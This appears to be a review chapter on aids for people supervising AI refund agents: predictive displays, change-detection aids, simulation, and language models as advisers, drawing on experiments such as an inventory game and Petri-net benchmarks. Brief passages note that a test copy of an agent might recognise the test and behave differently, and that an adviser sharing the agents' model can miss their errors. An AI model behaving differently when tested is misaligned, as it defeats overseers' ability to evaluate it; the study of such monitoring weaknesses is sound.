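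The benefit of a predictive display seems to depend on how much the delay harms driving. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) describes an experiment by Brudnak in which a half-second delay cut driving speed by 30 percent and more than doubled the deviation from the intended path. A predictive display brought speed back to about 90 percent of its undelayed level, but the deviation was still about 60 percent above normal. In *A low-cost predictive display for teleoperation*, Dybvik, Løland and colleagues (2021) found a 20 percent improvement among 57 people with a delay of 0.7 seconds. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, 29 people drove through a simulated city with a delay of only 0.15 seconds. That delay did not measurably harm their driving, so the display had little to correct and made no measurable difference.

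Goillau's experiments are closer to running a process. In one, students had to keep the readings on two meters within limits. Predictions that extended the recent trend cut the time outside the limits by up to 40 percent, and predictions from a perfect model cut it by up to 70 percent. In another, four experienced operators ran a chemical reactor with real equipment and a simulated reaction. When a recorder also drew the predicted temperature, average profit rose from £80 to £138 a batch. Predicting acidity, which changed faster, raised profit only from £70 to £78, a difference that could be due to chance.

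Predictions can also make people perform worse. In Goillau's pilot study, the program extrapolated from noisy readings without smoothing them first, so random jitter led to false forecasts, and people produced less with the display than without it. In an aircraft-guidance experiment by Rouse, people did worse with a 40-second prediction than with a 20-second one because they spent time correcting distant errors that would never have happened.

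### Aids that point out what has changed

A change-detection aid shows what has already changed, without predicting anything. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested one on 22 people who supervised a simulated system for holding a ship in position. They monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. The aid put an arrow beside every reading that had risen or fallen significantly. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half of the scenarios, they spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task.

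After an interruption, the arrows raised the share of correct responses from 58 to 78 percent, about the same as for people who had watched throughout without the arrows. They also reduced mental workload. But people still took 24 seconds to respond, compared with 26 without the arrows and 15 without an interruption. The arrows showed what had changed but did not remind people what they had been doing. The arrows did not help people who had not been interrupted.

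*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested a more detailed aid called CHEX, a table beside a radar screen that lists every change in every aircraft. In the first experiment, 51 students had to detect critical changes while classifying aircraft and defending their ship against hostile ones. Students with the table missed 14.9 percent of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the students with the table let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and reported a higher mental load. They spent 2.4 percent of the time looking at the table, and they looked at a changed aircraft without noticing the change more often than the students without it did.

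In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to spot critical changes. This time, students who had the table missed fewer changes, found them faster and reported a lower mental load.

At the refund desk, a full log of changes would therefore suit someone whose only job is to monitor the agents, while a few arrows would be more useful to an approver returning from lunch. The log should put important changes at the top, because in the radar simulation only eight of the 33 changes in every four minutes were critical. Neither aid replaces a cumulative-sum chart for detecting slow decline. The ship aid drew an arrow only when a reading had changed enough within five seconds, so a slow drift might never have triggered it.

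### Trying an action on a model first

In a what-if simulation, the supervisor tries an action on a model before deciding whether to take it. A predictive display usually shows the predicted results of the current control settings, whereas a what-if simulation lets the supervisor compare several plans. Comparing plans takes time, so simulation is better suited to setting next month's approval threshold than to responding to a fraud that doubles every five minutes.

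Much of the early evidence comes from scheduling. Laios had people assign steel ingots to soaking pits, the furnaces that heat steel before rolling. A display for trying out plans cut scheduling errors by 75 percent when people knew exactly when each ingot would arrive, but the improvement was no longer reliable when arrival times were uncertain. Smith and Crabtree gave people who ran a simulated workshop a what-if tool. They used it heavily but did only slightly better than people without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

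A steelworks tried a similar tool. In simulation trials, it had raised the number of ingots rolled per shift by 10.5 percent, but in the plant the gain was very small. Schedulers often had to abandon their plans because steel and soaking pits were not available when expected. The simulation had included breakdowns, but it had left out the slow messages and poor coordination between real departments because members of the research team had played the neighbouring departments' staff.

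Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether such tools help. Goillau describes an air-traffic experiment in which pilots clearly preferred a display that predicted their flight path, though it did not significantly improve their performance. The reactor operators, by contrast, said the temperature prediction was of little practical use, yet their profits rose. A tool may also make people more confident without improving their decisions, as when a checklist raised the reviewers' confidence in wrong answers.

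Interactive climate simulators such as En-ROADS let users choose policies and immediately see the projected warming. People who expect atmospheric carbon dioxide to fall as soon as emissions do are making the accumulation error, which is stock-flow failure applied to the climate. Because the simulator draws the correct curve, users can choose a suitable policy without understanding why carbon dioxide keeps rising when emissions fall. To find out whether they have learned the principle, a researcher would have to take the simulator away and ask them about another stock, such as a backlog.

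### Language models that build simulations

Few refund teams could write a simulation, but a language model can write one from a description. Park, Vedula and colleagues tested four models on five such tasks in *LunaSim Copilot* in 2025: the growth of algae, a weight on a spring, a projectile, a catapult and a pair of stars. They scored each simulation against an answer key and gave points for correct format and clear layout. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 94.6 percent, DeepSeek-R1 91.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 90.6 and GPT-4o 66.8. Current models are much more capable and would probably score higher.

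A simulation can score well and still give wrong numbers. Claude's projectile simulation scored 77 percent, although an error in its equation for air resistance made the results wrong. In the catapult task, o3-mini used a sine where it needed a cosine and left out the weight of the catapult's arm, yet scored 80 percent. Four of the five tasks also came from physics, where a simulation can be checked against known laws, but there are no such laws for how customers will react to a new refund rule.

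Suppose small claims rise from 150 a day to 165 in the first week after the team stops checking them. One simulation assumes growth of 10 percent a week. Another assumes that growth slows as the number approaches 300, because only so many customers are willing to cheat:

next week = this week + 0.2 × this week × (1 − this week ÷ 300)

After two weeks, the two simulations predict 182 and 180 claims a day, which are too close to tell apart in noisy data. After ten weeks, they predict 389 and 267. A language model could build either simulation without mistakes in the equations, and the team would still not know which one matched reality.

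The team can at least rule out some bad simulations. If it sets new requests to zero, the simulated backlog should fall to zero and stay there. It can also start the simulation with data from three months ago, enter the rule changes it has made since then, and compare the forecast with what happened. The language model must not see those three months of results while building the simulation, or it could fit the equations to them.

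### What a display could predict about AI agents

The experiments tested predictive displays on vehicles, process plants and simulations of them, so using the displays with AI agents is an extension by analogy. Queues are the easiest place to start. If the backlog is 400, grows by 20 a day and must stay below 500, the display can show that five days remain. *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information* (Trujillo, 1998) tested a similar format in a flight simulator, showing pilots how long a reading would take to reach its alert range. The same calculation works for spending. If agents have $3,600 left in their budget and spend $600 a day, the money will last six days.

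Error rates are harder to predict because the team knows them only from samples. If staff find 10 wrong decisions in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. At 2,800 decisions a week, that means between about 150 and 490 wrong decisions next week, even if the agents do not change. A display that showed only the estimate of 280 would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

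The same agent can decide the same claim differently on different runs, so there may be no single prediction of its next choice. The team can run a test copy on the claim 20 times and count the results. If the copy pays 14 times, the chance that the live agent will pay is probably between 48 and 85 percent. Longer tasks are less predictable. If an agent takes its most likely action 90 percent of the time at each of ten steps, it follows the most likely path in only 35 percent of runs. The display should therefore show how often each outcome occurred, including rare and costly ones, instead of drawing one path.

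Such a test copy takes as long to work out each decision as the live agent does, so it is also not a fast model in Kelley's sense. It gets ahead only where the live agent has to wait, because a simulated customer can answer at once while a real one may take two days. To predict a quick series of payments, the team would have to pause the live agent until the test runs finished. Even then, the copy might recognise the test and behave differently.

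### When the model is wrong or out of date

A predictive display fails when the real system stops behaving like its model. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) gives the examples of a slippery road and a crosswind, which make predictions worse if the vehicle model does not include them. Matheson and colleagues assumed flat ground, but their displays predicted only three seconds ahead and started each prediction from the latest picture, so errors could not build up.

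Fresh starts protect a display much less when it looks days ahead. Suppose the refund display assumes that the backlog grows by 20 a day, but a model update has slowed the agents and it now grows by 50. From a backlog of 400, the display predicts 500 after five days, but the backlog actually reaches 650. If the program erases the old line every morning and draws a new one from the current backlog, the team may never notice that the forecasts are consistently too low.

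The display should therefore keep its old forecasts on the screen beside what happened. Kelley and Prosin developed a version of this, which they called an adaptive display. It compared earlier predictions with the system's current performance, and operators could see from a discrepancy that the system no longer followed the model. In simulations, operators diagnosed such changes faster and more accurately with this display.

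To show uncertainty, the program can draw a range instead of a line. If the backlog has recently grown by 10 to 40 a day, it will go from 400 to 500 in two and a half to ten days. Laios found that people scheduled ingots better when the display showed a range of arrival times for each one instead of a single estimate. Making the ranges about a fifth narrower didn't improve scheduling further, so a rough range may be good enough.

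A range does not remove the uncertainty, however. In Goillau's version of the ingot task, the display also showed intervals, but people still made more errors than when arrival times were certain. Their performance improved slightly at the highest level of uncertainty, apparently because they had stopped using the planning tool as intended. The team could end the forecast where the range becomes too wide to affect any decision. A range based on recent variation covers only the kinds of change that occurred recently, so next week's model update could push the backlog outside it on the first day.

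## Language models as advisers on dynamic decisions

A forecast, even one with a well-calibrated range, leaves the supervisor to decide what to do. A language model could recommend an action. To correct the errors that people make in microworlds, it would have to track stocks and corrections that have not taken effect yet, and recommend waiting when such a correction is pending. It would also have to detect changes in the system without mistaking noise for change. The supervisor would then have to follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which depends on the person as much as on the adviser.

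The closest evidence comes from an inventory game in which people ordered stock with advice from either a formula alone or a formula and a language model.

### The game and its formula

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, simulated a shop that sells one product. In each period the shop places an order, receives earlier orders and sells what it can. Customers who find the shelf empty buy nothing:

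stock next period = max(0, stock + arrivals − demand)

profit = margin × sales − storage cost × stock next period

The formula that gives advice is a standard ordering rule:

order = target − stock − orders on the way

target = (L + 1) × average demand + z × √(L + 1) × standard deviation of demand

L is the promised delivery time, and z sets a safety margin that grows as storage gets cheaper relative to a lost sale. The order can't be negative, and a cap keeps it from going far above one period's demand. In Sterman's terms, the formula has α = 1 and β = 1, so it fully accounts for the supply line.

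Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, delivery takes four periods, and each sale earns four times what it costs to store an item for one period. Then z is 0.84 and the target is 5 × 100 + 0.84 × √5 × 25 = 547. With 107 items in stock and 400 on the way, the formula gives an order of 40.

If 200 of those 400 items are lost in transit, the shop needs 240 more, and the formula should order 141, the most its cap allows. It still orders 40, because it assumes that every order arrives. The lost items also stay in its count of the supply line, so it subtracts them again in every later period. People tend to make the opposite error and neglect the supply line.

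### What the models added

Baek and colleagues built 1,320 test cases. For 720, they generated the demand using ten patterns, such as steady demand, a sudden fall or a rising trend. The other 600 used a year of sales data for 200 H&M fashion products. Orders arrived immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay, with one order in four never arriving. The score is the profit as a share of what the shop would earn by meeting all demand without storing anything, and a loss counts as zero.

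These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash. The last three columns leave out the cases with random delays.

| Who set the order | All cases | Random delays and lost orders | Steady demand | Sudden fall | Rising trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.626 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 | 0.653 | 0.567 | 0.749 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.385 | 0.771 | 0.611 | 0.761 |
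| Formula, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 | 0.218 | 0.780 | 0.656 | 0.791 |

The model was good at detecting lasting changes in one direction. It also took into account that swimwear sells in spring, and it could identify lost orders. In one case the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 items as on the way. The model calculated that only 390 could still arrive and ordered 210.

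The model was much worse at managing stock in transit. With steady demand and storage as costly as a lost sale, the formula scored 0.778 and the model 0.619 when orders arrived at once. When orders took four periods to arrive, the formula scored 0.519 and the model 0.015. The model also kept about the same amount of spare stock regardless of storage costs. It had stock left over in 74 percent of periods when storage was expensive and 76 percent when it was cheap.

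The model also reported changes that had not happened. In one case, demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and one period's demand was 145. The model described this as a lasting rise and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but demand was 115 and then 89. With that much variation, demand of 145 or more occurs about once in 28 periods, or nearly twice in a 50-period game. Students overreacted similarly in noisy, stable systems, so a model can make the same error that a supervisor wants it to correct.

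Grok 4.1 Fast gave similar results. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.461 when it was given the formula's recommended order, hardly better than the formula alone, apparently because it tended not to use the recommendation. All three are small, fast models that newer ones have surpassed.

When delivery times were known, the best results came from having the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. When orders could disappear, letting the model adjust the formula's result worked better. The refund team's list of pending changes can go wrong in the same way as the formula. If the agents never apply a new rule, the list keeps subtracting an expected fall in fraud that will never happen. A model that reads the agents' records might notice this before the expected date has passed, but nobody has tested a model for this purpose on a list like the refund team's.

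### People with the final say

In the preregistered classroom experiment, 69 people played up to three games each, selling swimwear, a blazer or trousers, with a different form of help in each game. Not everyone finished, which left 187 games to analyse. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the model on the same three games without people.

| Who set the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
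| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Same model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order and the model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw the model's advice did better than people who saw only the formula's advice, and better than the model did alone. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

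People departed from the model's advice when they had something to add. In the trousers game, a quarter of the orders never arrived and the model did not always detect this, so in the later periods people ordered more than it recommended. With the blazer, they ordered less than it recommended in summer and more towards autumn. They also tended to depart from the advice just after demand jumped, which could reflect good judgment or the usual overreaction to the latest signal. Baek and colleagues did not measure how much profit each kind of departure earned.

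The arrangement with occasional guidance most resembles supervising an AI agent, and it did poorly. The model placed the orders, and every four periods the person could send it a written message. The average score was slightly below that of the same model with no guidance, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. One participant wrote "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving", which gives a direction but no amount. The model had to choose the amount, and the person could not correct it until the next pause.

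People acted less often in this arrangement than in the successful one, and they also lost control of the amount. The experiment can't show which change mattered more. Letting people change the order itself, but only every fourth period, would separate the two effects. Baek and colleagues add that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow the gap.

A refund manager can't review 400 decisions a day along with a model's reasons for each. But the manager personally makes only a few decisions, such as where to set the approval threshold, and could take advice on each of them. The experiment suggests that such advice could help, but that occasional general remarks are unlikely to steer the agents well.

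### How many people gained

A higher average does not prove that anyone using the model scored better than both the model alone and their own unaided play. Weak players might have copied the model while strong players ignored it. Ruling this out requires each person's scores with and without advice, as well as the model's own score. Nobody played the same game both ways, so the results do not show how much any individual gained.

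Baek and colleagues prove that the two groups' scores still give a minimum:

share who gain ≥ largest value, over all scores t, of (share whose better separate score is t or less − share who score t or less with advice)

Suppose the better of the separate scores is 0.5 or less for 70 percent of people, but only 30 percent score 0.5 or less with advice. Even if that 30 percent all come from the original 70 percent, the other 40 percent must have risen above 0.5 with advice, so at least 40 percent of people gained.

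The estimated minimum was 60.5 percent for swimwear, 30.2 percent for the blazer and 35.9 percent for trousers. The last two figures warrant caution because there were only about 21 people for each game and form of help. If 42 people with identical help were split at random into two groups of 21, the largest gap between the groups would still average about 17 percentage points.

The minimum also excludes people who lost. In the blazer game, where the model did well alone, the average gain over the better separate score was −0.012. The average gain was clearly above zero only in the swimwear game. The people "without AI" had the formula's advice, so the experiment did not test people working unaided.

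### Why teams often do worse than their better member

Most experiments have turned out less well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their own meta-analysis of 2024, which combined many experiments on people working with AI. They measured differences in standard deviations:

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
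| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The earlier analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, while the new one covers generative AI, and the two share few studies. The new analysis uses 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of them include the AI working alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any single workplace.

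According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the human-AI teams in the 2024 analysis lost performance in decision tasks and gained in creating content. The teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when it was better. Studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss.

A strong adviser is hard to improve on. Suppose a model's yes-or-no advice is right 90 times in 100, and a manager wrongly rejects a tenth of the good advice. The manager then gets nine decisions wrong that the model had right, and has to catch nine of the model's ten errors to do as well as the model alone. If the model were right 60 times in 100, the same manager would reject six good recommendations and need to catch only six of 40 errors.

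The inventory game was a decision task, but its two partners were about equally good. After every period, its players also learned what customers had bought. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such feedback matters. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member. When people got both explanations and feedback, teams did about 0.3 better, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48.

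None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the reason, the refund team is at a disadvantage because it waits six weeks for results, and Berger and colleagues point out that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

### Keeping track of a changing state

An adviser must keep count to know when to wait. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In a net for the refund desk, the step "start review" might remove one token from "claims waiting" and one from "approvers free" and add one to "under review". The questions include how few steps it takes to collect a given number of tokens in one place, how many different states the net can reach, and whether it can get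 stuck.

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 83% | 53% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 97% | 75% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 31% | 26% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the best models are good at this task, and newer ones would probably do better. But the same model can go from reliable to nearly useless when a company lowers its reasoning effort to save money.

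Koussios and colleagues also had a model classify 2,960 wrong answers by the first mistake in each. As effort rose, the sample contained fewer search and logic failures, but about as many bookkeeping mistakes, such as misreading a connection or miscounting tokens. The sample included at most three failures of each kind of question from each model, so it can't show how often such mistakes occur overall. Models also consistently underestimated the smallest number of steps needed to reach a target. An adviser with that bias might tell a manager that the backlog can clear sooner than it can.

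The nets have exact rules and no noise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas tested models on problems closer to those that produce stock-flow failure. They gave three models the exams that 28 students had taken in a graduate course on stocks, flows and delays, and the course instructor marked the answers. On the midterm, ChatGPT 5.2 scored 78, Gemini 3 scored 76 and DeepSeek scored 60, against a class average of 67. All three beat the class average on the final.

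One midterm question asked for a graph of a stock, given its inflow and outflow, much like the sketching version of the department store task. The students averaged 91, ChatGPT 80, Gemini 60 and DeepSeek 13. But the models lost many marks for describing the graph in words instead of drawing it, and most of their descriptions were reasonable, so the result is only weak evidence that models misunderstand accumulation.

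A model that knows the principle may also fail to apply it day after day. In *StoreBench* (2026), models running simulated shops on their own restocked too little or too late in 26 percent of trials, and *RetailBench* (2026) reports that models often fail to follow up on the delayed results of their own actions. It would be safer for the refund team to calculate the backlog and the pending effects with ordinary software, and to ask the model whether the assumptions behind those figures still hold.

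### When the adviser shares the agents' errors

A company may well use the same language model for its refund agents and for the adviser that helps the manager oversee them. If the adviser misreads a tracking page in the same way as the agents, it will not flag their refusals as mistakes.

Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 100 claims. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to theirs and it misses one error in ten, it will miss 10 of these refusals. If half of the refusals come from a misreading that the adviser shares, it will miss those 50 and a tenth of the rest, 55 in all. The manager will then see most of the wrong refusals marked as correct, and may take the agreement between the two systems as confirmation.

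Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared language models acting as traders. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, and checked whether what was left resembled other models' behaviour. Among 21 pairs of models, the resemblance was stronger when the two models were more capable, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Averaging the models reduced this leftover variation only so far:

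variation of the average = shared part + independent part ÷ number of models

A single model had a variance of 0.021, of which about 0.010 was shared across models. Averaging two models would reduce the variance to about 0.016, and averaging more could not reduce it below 0.010. These figures come from trading, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for judgments about refunds. The cybersecurity tests also suggest overlap between models, since most of the models compared with Mythos 5 had the same gap between answers and actions.

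A different kind of check should make fewer of the same errors. In the inventory game, the formula miscounted lost orders but never treated noise as a trend, while the model did the reverse. People caught some of the lost orders that the model missed. At the refund desk, the team could compare refusals with the carrier's delivery records, or have staff settle a sample of claims without seeing the agents' notes. To measure how often the adviser shares the agents' errors, the team can also give it 50 old claims that the agents got wrong, mixed with 50 they got right, and count how many of the wrong ones it flags.

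### Knowing when to follow the advice

A manager who accepts every recommendation gains nothing from being able to reject them, and one who rejects too many loses the benefit of a good adviser. The average score alone doesn't show which problem occurred, so a useful test separately measures how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

Written reasons may not help people tell a real trend from a false one, because a model can explain both equally fluently. If an adviser wrongly recommends waiting, nothing happens for weeks to show the mistake, and the manager may feel prudent the whole time.

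A record of past advice is a better basis for trust, but it builds up slowly. If the manager changes the threshold every six weeks, 20 results take more than two years to collect. Even if 18 of the 20 recommendations were right, the adviser's true success rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. The supplier would probably also have replaced the model by then. The team can collect evidence faster by replaying old decisions, as long as the adviser can't see how they turned out. The team can also ask the manager to write down a decision before reading the advice, which at least shows how often the advice changes the decision.

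### The experiment that is missing

The typical study Berger and colleagues examined was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise caution that their averages do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The inventory game had delays and repeated decisions, but its players ran a shop rather than overseeing agents whose behaviour could change.

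The missing experiment would have people supervise a simulated refund desk staffed by AI agents for half an hour each working day over six weeks. Results would arrive a week late. The agents' model would change abruptly in the second week, and their accuracy would begin to decline slowly in the fourth. One group would see the usual charts. A second would also see the calculated backlog and the effects that had not yet appeared. The third and fourth groups would see all of that and also get advice from a language model, which would be the agents' own model for the third group and a different model for the fourth. The researchers would also run each adviser without a person to find out whether the people added anything.

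A few of the recommendations would be deliberately wrong, some advising action when supervisors should wait and others the reverse. The researchers would record the total cost, how many corrections supervisors made while an earlier one was still taking effect, how long they took to notice each change, and how much of the wrong advice they followed. In the last week, the researchers would withdraw the advice to see whether supervisors could still do the job.

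Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 64 people in each, or 256 across all four groups. At 15 hours per person, they would have to be paid for 3,840 hours of work. A cheaper first step would keep only the second and third groups, to test whether a language model adds anything to figures that ordinary software can calculate.
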